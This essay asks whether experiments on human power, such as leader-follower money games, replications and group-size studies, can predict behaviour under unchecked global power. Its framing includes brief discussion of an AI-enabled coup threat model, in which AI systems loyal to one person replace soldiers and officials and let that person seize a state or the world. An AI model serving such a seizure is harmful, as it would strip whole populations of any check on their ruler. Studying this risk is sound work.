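# Can research on human power be extended to authority no one has ever held?

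## The question, and what "more power" means

Research on power and behaviour studies what people do once they can control what happens to others, even against those others' wishes. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the early 1970s, and the field grew fast after 2000. In *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?*, Galinsky, Turek and colleagues (2024) found by keyword search 59 papers with power experiments from 2001 to 2005 and 412 from 2016 to 2020. Historians and political scientists have studied office-holders with more power than any laboratory could give. Neither body of research includes anyone with unchecked global power, meaning control over everyone by one agent whom nobody can refuse, punish or remove. It is an open question whether the research can still support a prediction about such an agent.

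The usual answer comes from Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian. In April 1887 he wrote to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman whose history of the papacy he had reviewed, that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". The letter, which opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), is about how historians should judge dead rulers. Creighton gave popes and kings the benefit of the doubt. Acton wanted historians to presume wrongdoing, with the presumption "increasing as the power increases", because the law had never held these rulers responsible and only historians still could.

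The two halves of the sentence have very different standing as causal claims. The first is a generalisation from cases, which later research gives decent support, and its hedge, "tends to", is about right. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) reviews the experiments, including one in which high-ranking five-year-olds gave fewer stickers to a child in need than low-ranking ones did, even when the experimenters had assigned the rank. It also lists many factors that can weaken or reverse the tendency, including the holder's character, the task and the culture.

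Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The second half drops "tends to" and extrapolates from the cases he had seen to absolute power, where he had none. The rulers in his own examples lacked absolute power because they depended on other people. The medieval popes who ran the Inquisition needed, as he says himself, a special tribunal with special functionaries. Elizabeth I, if what he had heard was true, asked a gaoler, Sir Amias Paulet, to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and Paulet refused.

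The historian Herbert Butterfield later complained, in a passage that the online library Eliohs reproduces, that Acton's thesis might excuse a ruler as much as condemn him. If the office does the corrupting, the man is presumably less to blame. Acton could leave open whether it does, since he was blaming rulers either way, but anyone who wants to predict what a particular person would do with total power has to answer that question.

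The people who want such a prediction today are mostly thinking about AI. Some are interested in human imitations, which are artificial systems that decide as a particular person would, such as an emulated brain or a model trained on the person's behaviour. These appeal to people who worry that a very capable machine might have alien goals, because an imitation of a decent person should have that person's judgement. But it would also have whatever weaknesses that judgement shows under great power. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, has argued that human values may fail in unfamiliar conditions much as a machine-learning system fails on data unlike its training data.

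Others worry about a human who commands AI systems. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that systems better than the top human experts could let a very small group, or one person, seize a state. That person could staff the army and the civil service with systems loyal to him alone, and could then replace even his closest allies. If this happened in the country that leads in AI, he might gain effective control of the rest of the world too. Forethought says that this "could lead to atrocities". How likely atrocities are depends on what someone in that position would want to do, and no one has ever been in it.

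### How psychologists give people power

Comparing bosses with clerks doesn't isolate the effect of power, because greedy people may seek out the boss's job. Any difference between the two groups could reflect who became a boss as well as what the job did to them. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning power at random, but then they can study only the kinds of power that a university can give a stranger for an afternoon.

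The easiest method is to have participants write about a memory. Some write about an incident in which they controlled whether another person got something, or had to evaluate someone. Others write about a time when they were the subordinate, or about what they did yesterday. Everyone then does the same task. In *From power to action* (2003), Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee exposed participants to an annoying fan, and those prompted to feel powerful were more likely to do something about it. In another experiment, the same prompt made people more likely to act in a social dilemma, where private gain conflicts with the good of the group. This held whether the action helped the others or hurt them.

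Role play comes a little closer to real power. In one design that Guinote describes, participants act as managers and subordinates. The managers receive a fixed sum, while the subordinates' pay depends on how the managers rate their output. In another, by Fiske and Dépret, participants judged applicants for an internship, and the powerful group learned that their decisions would have a 30% impact on the outcome. When someone cites "the effects of power" in an argument about tyrants, it is useful to remember that some of the evidence comes from people with only partial influence over an internship.

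Economists prefer to study power with money. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum and the other must accept the division. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power*, recommend versions in which the experimenter varies how many passive players the dictator affects and which options the dictator can choose. Some options can raise the dictator's payoff while lowering the group's total, so choosing them is antisocial. One such experiment compared leaders who had one follower with leaders who had three.

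Sturm and Antonakis criticize the memory task because a participant who has just written an essay about having power can guess what the study is about. When she then faces a decision about selfishness, she may do what she thinks powerful people do. A participant who wrote about yesterday gets no such hint, so if the two groups behave differently, nobody can tell whether power or the hint was the cause. Sturm and Antonakis also distinguish feeling powerful from being powerful, since a person who remembers an old job as a shift supervisor controls nobody during the test.

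Guinote, however, reports that the different methods generally produce similar effects, which would be odd if the memory task were only measuring good guesses. Sturm and Antonakis had already argued that agreement between methods would not make the memory results genuine. Galinsky and colleagues examined the distribution of p-values across 270 significant effects. If researchers had mostly squeezed chance results under the usual threshold of 0.05, the values should not cluster near zero, and they do. That is good evidence against the suspicion that the literature is noise. It doesn't answer the complaint about scripts, though, because people who play along with an experimenter also produce real differences between groups. For a question about amounts of power, the experiments with real payoffs are the most useful, because they give someone actual control over others and the experimenter can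 vary how much.

Guinote calls approach-inhibition theory the dominant one in the field in the decade before her review. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, start from the idea that people have one motivational system that drives them towards rewards and another that responds to threats by halting what they are doing and making them watchful. Powerful people live among rewards and meet little interference, so the first system dominates. Their mood is good, they notice what they can get, they judge quickly and automatically, and they restrain themselves less. People without power face threats and punishment, so the second system dominates, and they attend closely to what others want. Guinote agrees that power strengthens people's drive, but she thinks it drives them towards whatever goal is salient, which is often one that comes with the job. She points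 to evidence that powerful people will wait for a larger sum of money when they could have a smaller one at once. The disagreement matters a lot for extrapolation, because on the first account more power makes people seek rewards more and restrain themselves less, while on Guinote's it makes them pursue whatever they were already after more intensely.

### What there is more of

The studies in Galinsky and colleagues' count of effects all compare a high-power group with a low-power group. This comparison can show the direction in which power changes behaviour, but not the dose-response relation, which is how an outcome changes as the amount of power changes. To plot that relation, researchers first need a definite measure of power.

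The same person may have a great deal of power in one setting and very little in the next, and power differs in kind as well as amount. Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, objects that many theories treat power as if it were a liquid, so that a person who holds 250 cubic centimetres of it outranks anyone with 200 and gives way to anyone with 300. In a 1972 experiment by Kipnis, people who could reward and punish their subordinates used harsher tactics, and appreciated their subordinates less, than people who had only the title. The ability to reward and punish could equally be called more power or a different kind of power.

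Overbeck also complains that social psychologists tend to study completely one-sided power and to write about "powerful people" as if nothing constrained them. She cites Riccardo Orizio, a journalist who interviewed fallen dictators, to suggest that real power holders may feel heavily constrained. This bears directly on extrapolation because, if she is right, laboratory researchers have in one respect been studying absolute power all along, though only in very small amounts.

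It helps to split the amount of power, or the dose, into five parts. Sturm and Antonakis define power as having "the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others", which includes two of them. Discretion covers how many courses of action the holder has and how much those actions can do to people. Asymmetry depends on whether others can refuse, punish the holder or remove him. The holder is accountable if he has to answer to someone who can reward, punish or remove him. The other three parts are the number of people affected, speed and duration. Speed means how fast the holder's decisions take effect compared with how fast other people can notice and respond, so a ruler whose decisions take effect slowly still counts as fast if the population responds even more slowly.

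The table compares some known holders of power on these components. The manager is made up but ordinary. Caligula was Roman emperor from 37 to 41. The Qianlong emperor ruled China from 1735 and abdicated in favor of his son in 1796, but kept control until he died in 1799. Mao Zedong led the People's Republic from 1949 to 1976. The population figures are rounded and come from the 2020 census for New York, recent United Nations estimates for India and the world, the Qing dynasty's registers for 1790 and China's 1953 census. The Roman figure is only a historians' estimate.

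| Holder | People affected | Options | Who can refuse, punish or remove | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leader | 3 | A short menu of payoffs | Followers cannot; the experimenter ends the session | Immediate, within the game | An hour or so |
| Manager | 10 | Tasks, ratings, some say over pay | Staff can quit; superiors can dismiss | Days | Years |
| Mayor of New York | 8.8 million | City budget, police, schools | Council, courts, voters, state governor | Weeks to years | Two four-year terms in a row |
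| Prime minister of India | 1.4 billion | Laws, taxes, armed forces | Parliament, courts, voters | Weeks to years | At most five years between elections |
| Caligula | 50 million or more | Life and death within the empire | Guards, generals, senators | Weeks to reach the frontiers | Under 4 years |
| Qianlong emperor | 300 million | Life and death within the empire | Officials who stall, rebels | Weeks to reach the far provinces | 63 years |
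| Mao Zedong | 583 million | Party, army, the whole economy | Party colleagues, army commanders | Hours to send an order, longer to enforce it | 27 years |
| Unchecked global power | 8 billion | Everything that humanity can do | Nobody | Possibly far faster than people can respond | Possibly without end |

A high value in one column doesn't imply a high value in the others. The student in the dictator game has a kind of power that few kings had, because the follower can't refuse and, since the game is usually anonymous, can't retaliate later. But that power covers only a few dollars. The prime minister of India governs more than a sixth of humanity, not far below Mao's share in 1953 (a little over a fifth), but the office carries much less power than Mao had, and a lost vote in parliament can remove its holder in an afternoon. Plotting behaviour against the number of subjects alone would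 put these two men side by side and leave the large differences in their behaviour unexplained.

No one in history has held the power in the last row, and the number of people isn't the main reason. The Qianlong emperor ruled about a third of everyone alive. Ruling everyone would mean ruling three times as many people, which is a much smaller increase than going from a laboratory leader's three followers to a mayor's millions.

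The other columns have no historical precedent. Caligula could have almost any Roman killed, but officers of his own guard killed him. As the Qianlong emperor aged into his eighties, his favourite, Heshen, grew enormously rich on the government's business, and the new emperor waited until Qianlong died to arrest Heshen. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successors had arrested his widow. All three rulers needed soldiers to obey and officials to pass on orders, and any of those people could delay, lie about the harvest or change sides. Overbeck traces to John Locke the stronger view that a ruler's power consists of his subjects' consent and ends when they withdraw it. Even if that view is too strong, Caligula's guards could turn on him, an option the follower in a dictator game lacks.

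Forethought's scenario removes these limits more or less one at a time. Loyal machines replace the soldiers and officials. They also keep preserving and pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future, so his death need not end the regime. They can do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Forethought states explicitly that all of this assumes systems well beyond those that existed when it published the report in April 2025. A human imitation in power could lack some of the same limits for simpler reasons, because software doesn't age and a guard can't stab it.

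### From a measured range to an unmeasured one

Suppose a child is 102 centimetres tall on her fourth birthday and 138 on her tenth, so she has grown about six centimetres a year. We can estimate that she was about 126 centimetres tall at eight, and we will probably be close. This is interpolation, which fills in a value between measurements. Extrapolation estimates a value outside the measured range. If we use the same growth rate to predict her height at forty, we get 318 centimetres, or more than ten feet. The prediction fails because the growth plates in her bones will close in her teens, which we could not have learned by measuring her height between four and ten. Measuring her every week would have given us a more precise growth rate, but it would not have improved the prediction for forty.

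Whether extrapolation works depends on whether somebody understands the mechanism that produced the line and can say what happens to that mechanism outside the range. Astronomers correctly predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know what forces move the Moon and know that those forces will keep operating. The parent could have predicted well too, with some knowledge of bones.

The size of the jump in power depends on the column. Going from three followers to eight billion people is an increase by a factor of more than two billion, although historical rulers fill in much of the gap. We can't compute such a factor for removal, because no one has shown that a ruler whom guards can kill and a ruler whom nobody can kill can be placed on one scale. A mechanism that works through fear of the guards would stop for a ruler nobody can kill. A qualitative break is a point at which a mechanism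 stops or reverses, so that the measured relation no longer holds. The second half of Acton's dictum assumes that there is no such break between the popes and absolute power. Checking that assumption means asking, for each mechanism by which power changes behaviour, whether it would continue, level off, reverse or stop.

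## The curve measured in the laboratory, and what happens when it is extended

Few experiments measure the effects of power at even two levels. The clearest exception is the money game in which leaders had either one follower or three. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran two versions of it at a Swiss business school and reported both in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015).

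### One follower or three

The first study took place in three classes with 478 students. The researchers picked 162 leaders at random and made everyone else a follower. Each leader made a single anonymous decision about pay, knowing that the people it affected were sitting in the same room. Leaders had either one follower or three, and either three options or four. No leader knew that the other versions existed.

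| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Group total | Each of three followers gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 410 | 190 | 790 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 420 | 210 | 840 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 400 | 170 | 780 |
| Very antisocial (four-option version only) | 370 | 10 | 380 | 130 | 760 |

A hundred points were worth $5.60. The instructions used none of these labels except "default", and simply numbered the options.

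With one follower and three options, the probability that a leader made an antisocial or very antisocial choice was .39. It was .61 with three followers, .59 with a fourth option, and .78 with both. These figures come from a probit model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives each leader a score, adds a fixed amount for having more followers and another for having more options, and converts the total into a probability. A total of zero means a probability of .50, and the probability approaches 1 as the total rises and 0 as it falls. Adding two followers raised the score about as much as adding one option.

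Adding followers also reduced the harm to each one. An antisocial choice always cost the followers 60 points in total, so a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost 20 each. A leader with three followers could reasonably think that she was hurting nobody very much. Bendahan and colleagues admit this but defend the design. Had each follower lost 60, they would have had to raise the leader's gain to preserve the ratio between gain and loss, and leaders might then have simply responded to the money. They add that officials who raid a treasury also take little from each taxpayer. That is true of embezzlement, but it makes the number of followers a poor measure of how many people a tyrant can hurt. With eight billion followers, the same design would describe a ruler who gains $2.80 while humanity loses $3.36 in total.

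The fourth option offered the leader three times the gain of the antisocial option, so adding it could change her behaviour even if her willingness to cheat stayed the same. For example, a leader who would cheat only for at least $5 would turn down the antisocial option, worth an extra $2.80, but take the very antisocial one, worth an extra $8.40.

### The same leaders, given more power

In the second study, the researchers wanted to observe the same people before and after they gained power, and to make sure everyone knew what a decent leader would do. They asked 270 students which option a responsible leader should choose. The default got 81% of the votes, the prosocial option 16% and the antisocial option 3%. The researchers announced the result before the game began.

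The analysis covered 168 leaders, who all started with one follower and three options and made five decisions. Then 72 of them received two more followers for the next five decisions, and for the last five they also received a fourth, very antisocial option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout, so their choices show how much behaviour drifts with repetition alone. The stakes were fairly high for this kind of research, with leaders taking home $59 on average.

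Among the leaders who gained power, the estimated probability of choosing antisocially all five times rose from .20 to .25 to .39 over the three stages. In the comparison group it was .14, .13 and .15. The probability of never choosing antisocially fell from .40 to .34 to .22 in the group that gained power, and stayed at about .50 in the comparison group.

Most of the increase came when the very antisocial option was added. The step from .20 to .25, when the number of followers rose, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06), while the step from .25 to .39, when the option was added, passed it easily. Thinly spread harm can't explain why leaders chose this option, because it took 60 points from each of three followers, the same amount the antisocial option had taken from the single follower at the start. The larger gain might explain it. The option was always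 added after the extra followers, so the study can't show what effect it would have had without them.

Nearly all the leaders had voted against the antisocial option. Of those who did, 47% in the comparison group and 19% in the group that gained power kept to their own standard through the last ten decisions. This is good evidence that power made a difference. But even in the comparison group, which had the least power on offer, more than half of these leaders broke a rule they had just endorsed, over about a dollar each time.

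The researchers had given personality tests and taken saliva samples some weeks earlier. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but a high score did not detectably protect them once their power grew. If this is right, an honest person chosen to hold power, or to be imitated, would start out making fewer antisocial choices, but those choices would increase with power at the same rate as anyone else's. The estimated effect of power was more than twice as large for leaders with testosterone one standard deviation above the average (1.91) as for leaders one below it (0.81). But Bendahan and colleagues measured testosterone without administering it, and the pattern appeared in a model with more than a dozen other predictors, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

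### A price for breaking the norm

Bendahan and colleagues account for these results with a model in which the leader weighs money against discomfort. Let x be how far the leader goes in taking from the followers, n the most that people accept as justified, and l what the leader earns from each unit of x. With starting wealth L, the leader's utility is

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

The last term is the psychological cost of breaking the norm. It is zero when x is at or below n, and each unit above n adds c(p). The model assumes that c(p) falls as power p rises, because in earlier experiments powerful people paid less attention to norms and to the suffering of others.

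A leader in this model always takes at least the norm, n, because there is no penalty for taking that much. If c(p) is above l, she loses more than she gains from each extra unit, so she stops at n. If c(p) is below l, she takes as much as her options allow. A small increase in power can therefore turn a restrained leader into an unrestrained one if it pushes c(p) below l.

Assuming that the cost falls with power doesn't determine how far it falls, and the prediction for unlimited power depends entirely on that. For example, if l is 1 and p is the number of followers, two invented leaders, Ana and Boris, could have costs of 0.5 + 1/p and 1.2 + 1/p. With one follower each, their costs are 1.5 and 2.2, and both respect the norm. With three, Ana's cost falls to 0.83 and she breaks the norm, while Boris's falls to 1.53 and he still respects it. Each additional follower lowers both costs by the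 same amount, but Boris's never goes below 1.2, so he will respect the norm even with eight billion followers.

Antisocial choices would rise to 100% if everybody were like Ana, but would level off at 80% if a fifth of people were like Boris. Experimenters who test only small amounts of power can't tell these populations apart. Some leaders in the second study never chose antisocially, even in the last stage. They may be like Boris, or they may be like Ana and would have chosen antisocially with more power.

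Bendahan and colleagues note that they made the cost proportional to the size of the violation for simplicity. If discomfort instead grows with the square of the violation, the cost is k(p)·(x − n)², and the leader stops where the discomfort from one more unit equals the gain from it, at x = n + l/(2k(p)). Halving k doubles the violation. This leader gets steadily worse as her power grows, but she doesn't jump to the worst option available. The two versions are hard to distinguish with four options in a classroom. With every option that humanity has, the leader with the proportional cost takes everything, while the leader with the squared cost stops at some point.

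The norm n and the threat of punishment could also change far outside the laboratory. The norm is whatever people accept from a leader with that much power, and the subjects of a god-king may accept a lot. The model has no term for punishment, because nobody could punish the leaders it describes, so it covers only self-restraint.

### How firm the measured points are

In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. Before choosing, the leaders read about their role and answered questions about three moral dilemmas unrelated to the game. The table compares the shares of leaders who chose antisocially with the estimates from the first Swiss study.

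| Followers and options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | .39 | .24 (10 of 42) |
| 3 followers, 3 options | .61 | .26 (9 of 34) |
| 1 follower, 4 options | .59 | .53 (23 of 43) |
| 3 followers, 4 options | .78 | .47 (14 of 30) |

The extra option again made a large difference, but the extra followers had no clear effect. Across both menus, 39% of leaders with one follower and 36% of leaders with three chose antisocially. A rough 95% interval for the change from one follower to three runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 13, which excludes the rise of about 20 points in the Swiss classrooms. Giurge and colleagues' statistical test gives a similar result (z = 0.82 for followers, 3.26 for options). But their outcome scale oddly ranks a prosocial choice as more self-interested than the default, so the plain head counts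 are easier to trust.

Even the effect of the extra option is somewhat uncertain. The researchers had excluded 14 leaders because their sessions were too small to keep them anonymous, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when those leaders were included. The researchers suggest that people hold back when they can work out whom they are hurting.

The number of followers did seem to affect how leaders thought. When considering the dilemmas, leaders with three followers gave 6.6 points less weight to principles of justice and the common good, on a scale where the average was 39. Perhaps answering the dilemmas first made leaders more careful with the money afterwards, which would help explain why fewer of them chose antisocially than in Switzerland. Two similar experiments therefore disagree about whether the number of followers affects how often leaders choose antisocially.

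The rest of the literature can't do much to settle it, because most researchers didn't test a range of power levels. In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 83% compared only two conditions. In 64% of all the studies, researchers compared high power with low power and had no neutral group. Such a study can't show whether the powerful participants changed or the powerless ones did, yet more than half the time the researchers attributed the result to high power. Suppose that people without power behave well because they are afraid of the boss, and that anyone without a boss behaves in the same ordinary way. The study would still find a large difference between high and low power, but giving a ruler more power would not change the ruler's behavior any further.

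The money game doesn't have this problem. Even its weakest leader had complete control over somebody's pay, so all four groups were on the powerful side of the scale, though not far along it. When Bendahan and colleagues asked 90 other students to rate the leaders' power from 1 to 7, the weakest leader scored 4.7 on average and the strongest 5.8. In *Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior*, Schaerer, Lee and colleagues (2018) raise a more general doubt. Because an experimenter tells participants what to do, watches them and pays them, they may feel low in power before the study begins, and a "high-power" condition may not raise them to a level that a real power holder would recognise.

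The same review also raises a problem with the memory task. Tasks like it, which evoke the experience of power, make up 54% of the methods researchers use, while 31% give people a role or actual control over resources. The review describes experiments by Rucker, Hu and Galinsky that bear on the suspicion that participants follow a script. When people concentrated on what power feels like, the powerless processed information more carefully than the powerful. When people concentrated on how the powerful are expected to behave, the powerful processed it more carefully. Expectations can therefore reverse an effect of power as well as inflate it.

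Some effects have also faded when researchers repeated their own work. In *When those who know do share*, Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg (2019) expected power to make people keep useful information from their team. Their first three experiments, with 435 participants, largely supported the predictions. They then ran two larger ones, with 870 participants, and registered the plans in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the data. Across all five, they found weak or no evidence that power reduces sharing. This doesn't count directly against the Swiss results, because withholding a clue in a puzzle is very different from taking money, but it shows that an effect found in three small experiments can mostly disappear in two large ones.

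People who hold power outside the laboratory could in principle extend the range, but researchers seldom study them. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's attitudes and behaviour towards others. Researchers manipulated power in 82% of the studies and measured the power people already had in only 17%. In most of the experiments, they also didn't specify how much power the other person had. This is a serious gap for research on unchecked power, where the other side has no power.

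### Three curves through two points

Suppose, even so, that the first Swiss study's figures are exactly right: with three options available, the probability of an antisocial choice is .39 with one follower and .61 with three. What would it be with ten followers, or eight billion? As an illustration only, .39 corresponds to −0.28 on the probit scale and .61 to +0.28, so the two extra followers added 0.56. There are many ways to extend the curve from there to larger numbers of followers.

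If each follower counts the same, every additional one adds 0.28 to the leader's score, so a leader with N followers scores 0.28 × (N − 2). A leader with ten followers would score 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of .99.

People often judge numbers by ratios. If they do so here, going from one follower to three would matter as much as going from three to nine. The score is then −0.28 + 0.51 × ln N, where N is the number of followers, so every tripling adds 0.56. Ten followers now give .81, and it takes a hundred to reach .98.

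Or perhaps leaders mind hurting one particular person but don't much mind hurting a group. In that case it matters only whether there is one follower or more than one, and the probability stays at .61 however large the group becomes.

| Followers | Each follower counts the same | Each tripling counts the same | Only "one or more than one" counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .39 | .39 | .39 |
| 3 | .61 | .61 | .61 |
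| 10 | .99 | .81 | .61 |
| 100 | above .99 | .98 | .61 |
| 8 billion | above .99 | above .99 | .61 |

All three curves go through both measured points, so testing ten thousand more leaders with one or three followers would give no reason to prefer one curve over another. An experiment with ten followers per leader would help, though it would require eleven students for every decision. Even then, someone could draw new curves that agree at one, three and ten followers but differ at a thousand.

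The data from Giurge and colleagues make extending the curve look even less reliable. With the two menus combined, the rate of antisocial choices was .39 for leaders with one follower and .36 for leaders with three. If each additional follower had the same effect, a leader with a hundred followers would almost never make an antisocial choice. That isn't believable, but the argument for it has the same form as the argument for .99.

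These are also all probabilities of taking a few dollars. A probability can't go above 1 however bad the ruler becomes, and even if he were certain to take the money, we couldn't infer from that whether he would starve a province.

### Predicting outside the data

The problem with the three curves is general. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove that the farther a prediction lies from the data, the more it depends on the choice of model. They warn that even when a model fits its data well, its answers to remote "what if" questions can come mostly from convenient assumptions that few people would defend if they saw them written out.

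They propose using the convex hull of the data to find out when this danger arises. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest observed value to the highest. With two variables, if each case were a pin on a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the pins. Predictions for points inside the hull are interpolation, and those for points outside it are extrapolation. The same idea works with more variables, although it is harder to picture.

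For the number of followers in the money game, the hull runs from one to three, so ten is outside it. The check is more useful with two variables, because a case can lie outside the hull even when neither of its values is unusual. If we grant that freedom from removal can be measured on a scale, we can plot it against the number of people affected. A manager affects few people and has little freedom. The prime minister of India affects very many people and has little freedom. The leader in a dictator game affects few people and, within the game, has complete freedom. The hull of these three points is a triangle. Somebody who affects very many people and has complete freedom would be at the fourth corner of the plot, outside the triangle. Adding emperors and dictators extends the hull towards that corner but doesn't reach it, because all of them had guards or officials who could turn on them.

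A prediction from outside the hull can still be correct if the researcher's assumptions about the form of the relation are right. King and Zeng (2009) concede in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, that their own measures may be too cautious in that case. But observational data can't test those assumptions, and researchers are usually not sure of them. Astronomers understand the Moon's motion well enough to predict eclipses, but nobody understands the effect of extra followers that well.

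One way to avoid false precision is to predict a range. The economist Charles Manski is known for starting with what the data imply on their own, then adding assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the answer. On their own, the data on leaders with one or three followers allow any probability of an antisocial choice under unchecked power, from 0 to 1. If the choice is of the same kind, the people are similar, and more power never makes antisocial choices less common, then the probability must be at least as high as it was for the most powerful leaders in the laboratory. That gives a range of .78 to 1 with the Swiss figures and .47 to 1 with those of Giurge and colleagues.

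The bound depends on the assumption that antisocial behaviour never falls as power rises. If a completely secure ruler would be milder than an insecure one, then antisocial behaviour can fall as power rises, at least at the top of the scale. The assumption rules out this possibility in advance, so the bound can't count as evidence against it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a different method in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Suppose a toxicologist wants to know whether a chemical that causes cancer in rats would cause it in people. She can trace the steps by which it causes cancer in rats, then check whether the human body does the same thing at the steps where the two species are likely to differ, such as how the liver breaks the chemical down. She does this because she can't feed the chemical to volunteers or simply extend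 the rats' dose-response curve to another species.

An obvious objection is that she apparently can't know the mechanism works the same way in people without already knowing what the chemical does to them, and then she wouldn't need the rats. Steel replies that she needs to compare only the steps where a relevant difference is likely, and that she can often do this without observing the final outcome.

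The comparison is harder with power because there is no ruler of the world to study. Researchers can instead study people who resemble one in a single respect, such as players whose partners can't refuse an offer or monarchs whom no election could remove. They can also work out what each mechanism needs to operate and whether a ruler of the world would still have it.

The Swiss results are consistent with several mechanisms that would have different effects at a larger scale. Perhaps leaders with three followers chose antisocially because each follower lost so little. If so, the effect should vanish for any act that ruins its victims, however many there are. Perhaps the larger gain tempted leaders who had a fourth option. In that case, the effect would last as long as the ruler wanted something they didn't yet have, which might not be very long for someone who controls everything. Or perhaps,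 as Bendahan and colleagues think, power made leaders care less about the norm. Then the outcome depends on how much a person would still care about it if nobody could object.

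## Where the effect could level off

An effect that grows with power in the laboratory could stop growing for several unrelated reasons. Leaders may already be choosing the worst option the experiment offers, so the results wouldn't show it if they got worse. That would be a limit of the experiment and not evidence about how a ruler would behave. The psychological change may also be complete, since a leader who already cares nothing about her followers can't care less. Or the leader may already get everything she wants. People who expect absolute power to be milder than the trend suggests are usually counting on one of the last two reasons.

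### When the options run out

In the Swiss money game, a leader with one follower and three options could take at most 60 points. A leader who wanted 180 would have made the same choice as one content with 60, so the data don't distinguish them. Adding a fourth option helped a little, but the .78 reported for the most powerful group combines antisocial and very antisocial choices, so it wouldn't change if a leader moved from one to the other.

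Dictator games have the same problem, because a dictator normally can't give less than nothing. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites a meta-analysis by Engel in which dictators gave nothing 36% of the time. More power could not make those people look any more selfish. If average giving stops falling as power increases, that might mean power has stopped changing anyone, or only that many people already give nothing.

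### When people can't become more indifferent

Some psychological changes could be complete at modest levels of power. The psychologist Susan Fiske proposed that powerful people pay little attention to others because they don't depend on them, because they have too much else to deal with, or because they have dominant personalities and don't want to. Guinote lists these reasons together, but more power would not strengthen them all equally. The leader in a dictator game already doesn't depend on her follower at all, so a ruler of the world could not depend on her subjects any less. Overload could keep getting worse, since eight billion subjects compete for attention far more than ten employees do. A dominant personality is a trait the holder already has, whatever the size of the job.

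The level at which a person stops changing also matters. A flat line could come from a leader who has no concern for others left to lose, or from one who stopped changing while she still had plenty. The invented Boris is an example of the second kind, since his discomfort at breaking a norm never fell below 1.2.

Other effects might follow the logarithm of power, as the perceived loudness of a sound very roughly follows the logarithm of its intensity. Each tripling of followers would then add the same amount, so the effect would grow more and more slowly but never stop growing. Going from three followers to eight billion would add about twenty times as much as going from one to three.

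The effect of lowering a ruler's risk of removal can't stay logarithmic all the way to zero. If it did, cutting his risk of overthrow from 10% a year to 1% would change him as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. There are infinitely many such steps before zero, so he would have to change by an infinite amount, which is impossible. Presumably the effect stops once the risk is too small for him to notice, which could happen while his guards are still able to kill him.

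The best evidence of levelling off concerns the number of people affected. In *Us and Them*, Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2014) had 383 Munich students decide how many units of a good to provide, from 0 to 10. In the main games, each unit earned the decider one token, earned a poorer participant about as much, and cost each payer one token. There were 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers, and each student saw only one group size. Students provided about a quarter less with three payers than with one. Beyond three, the number hardly mattered, and students provided an average of 5.83 units with six payers and 5.68 with forty.

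Any one student's decision was less likely to count in larger groups, which could have made generosity cheaper, but this probably doesn't explain the result. In simple dictator games, where the payers lost nothing, the same students gave about the same amount whatever the group size.

The Munich experiment also supports the suspicion that Swiss leaders with three followers chose antisocially more often because each follower lost less. In Munich, each payer's loss per unit stayed the same, and deciders took less from each person when there were three than when there was one. But the games differ in other ways, especially in that the Munich deciders were also helping somebody poor.

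Schumacher and colleagues fit the results with a model in which the decider gives the payers a combined weight. That weight rises when the number of payers goes from one to three, then approaches a limit. If forty payers together get about as much weight as three, each of the forty gets less than a tenth as much as each of the three. If the same limit applied to eight billion people, each would get almost no weight.

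People may be more sensitive to the number of people affected when they can compare group sizes. Schumacher and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist James Andreoni, in which doubling the number of recipients, with the same amount for each, made a gift worth about 1.6 times as much to the giver. If that rate held for groups as large as eight billion, which nobody has tested, eight billion people would count as much as about five million people given full weight. That is a heavy discount, but a much smaller one than counting them as three.

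*Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016) summarises a later version with up to 32 payers. About 65% of participants ignored group size in at least one kind of game. Even among the people who gave most to the poor participant in simple dictator games, about a quarter took the maximum from the payers once the costs were large and widely spread.

### Larger stakes

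Experimenters can also raise the amount of money a participant controls. This increases one part of the dose, how much the holder's actions can affect somebody, but still only one person is affected. Larney and colleagues combined 31 comparisons of smaller and larger stakes, with 3,233 participants. They included only comparisons that used real money participants had not earned, and expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

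| | Ultimatum game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 13 | 18 |
| Effect of larger stakes (d) | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 95% interval | −0.10 to 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Median high stake | $100 | $20 |
| Largest stake | More than a year's income | 100 days' pay |
| Median ratio of high stake to low | 10 | 4.5 |

A positive d means that people offered a smaller share when more money was at stake. Dictators offered a slightly smaller share, while proposers in the ultimatum game, whose partners could refuse the offer, barely changed theirs. The difference between the two games was not statistically significant (p = .16).

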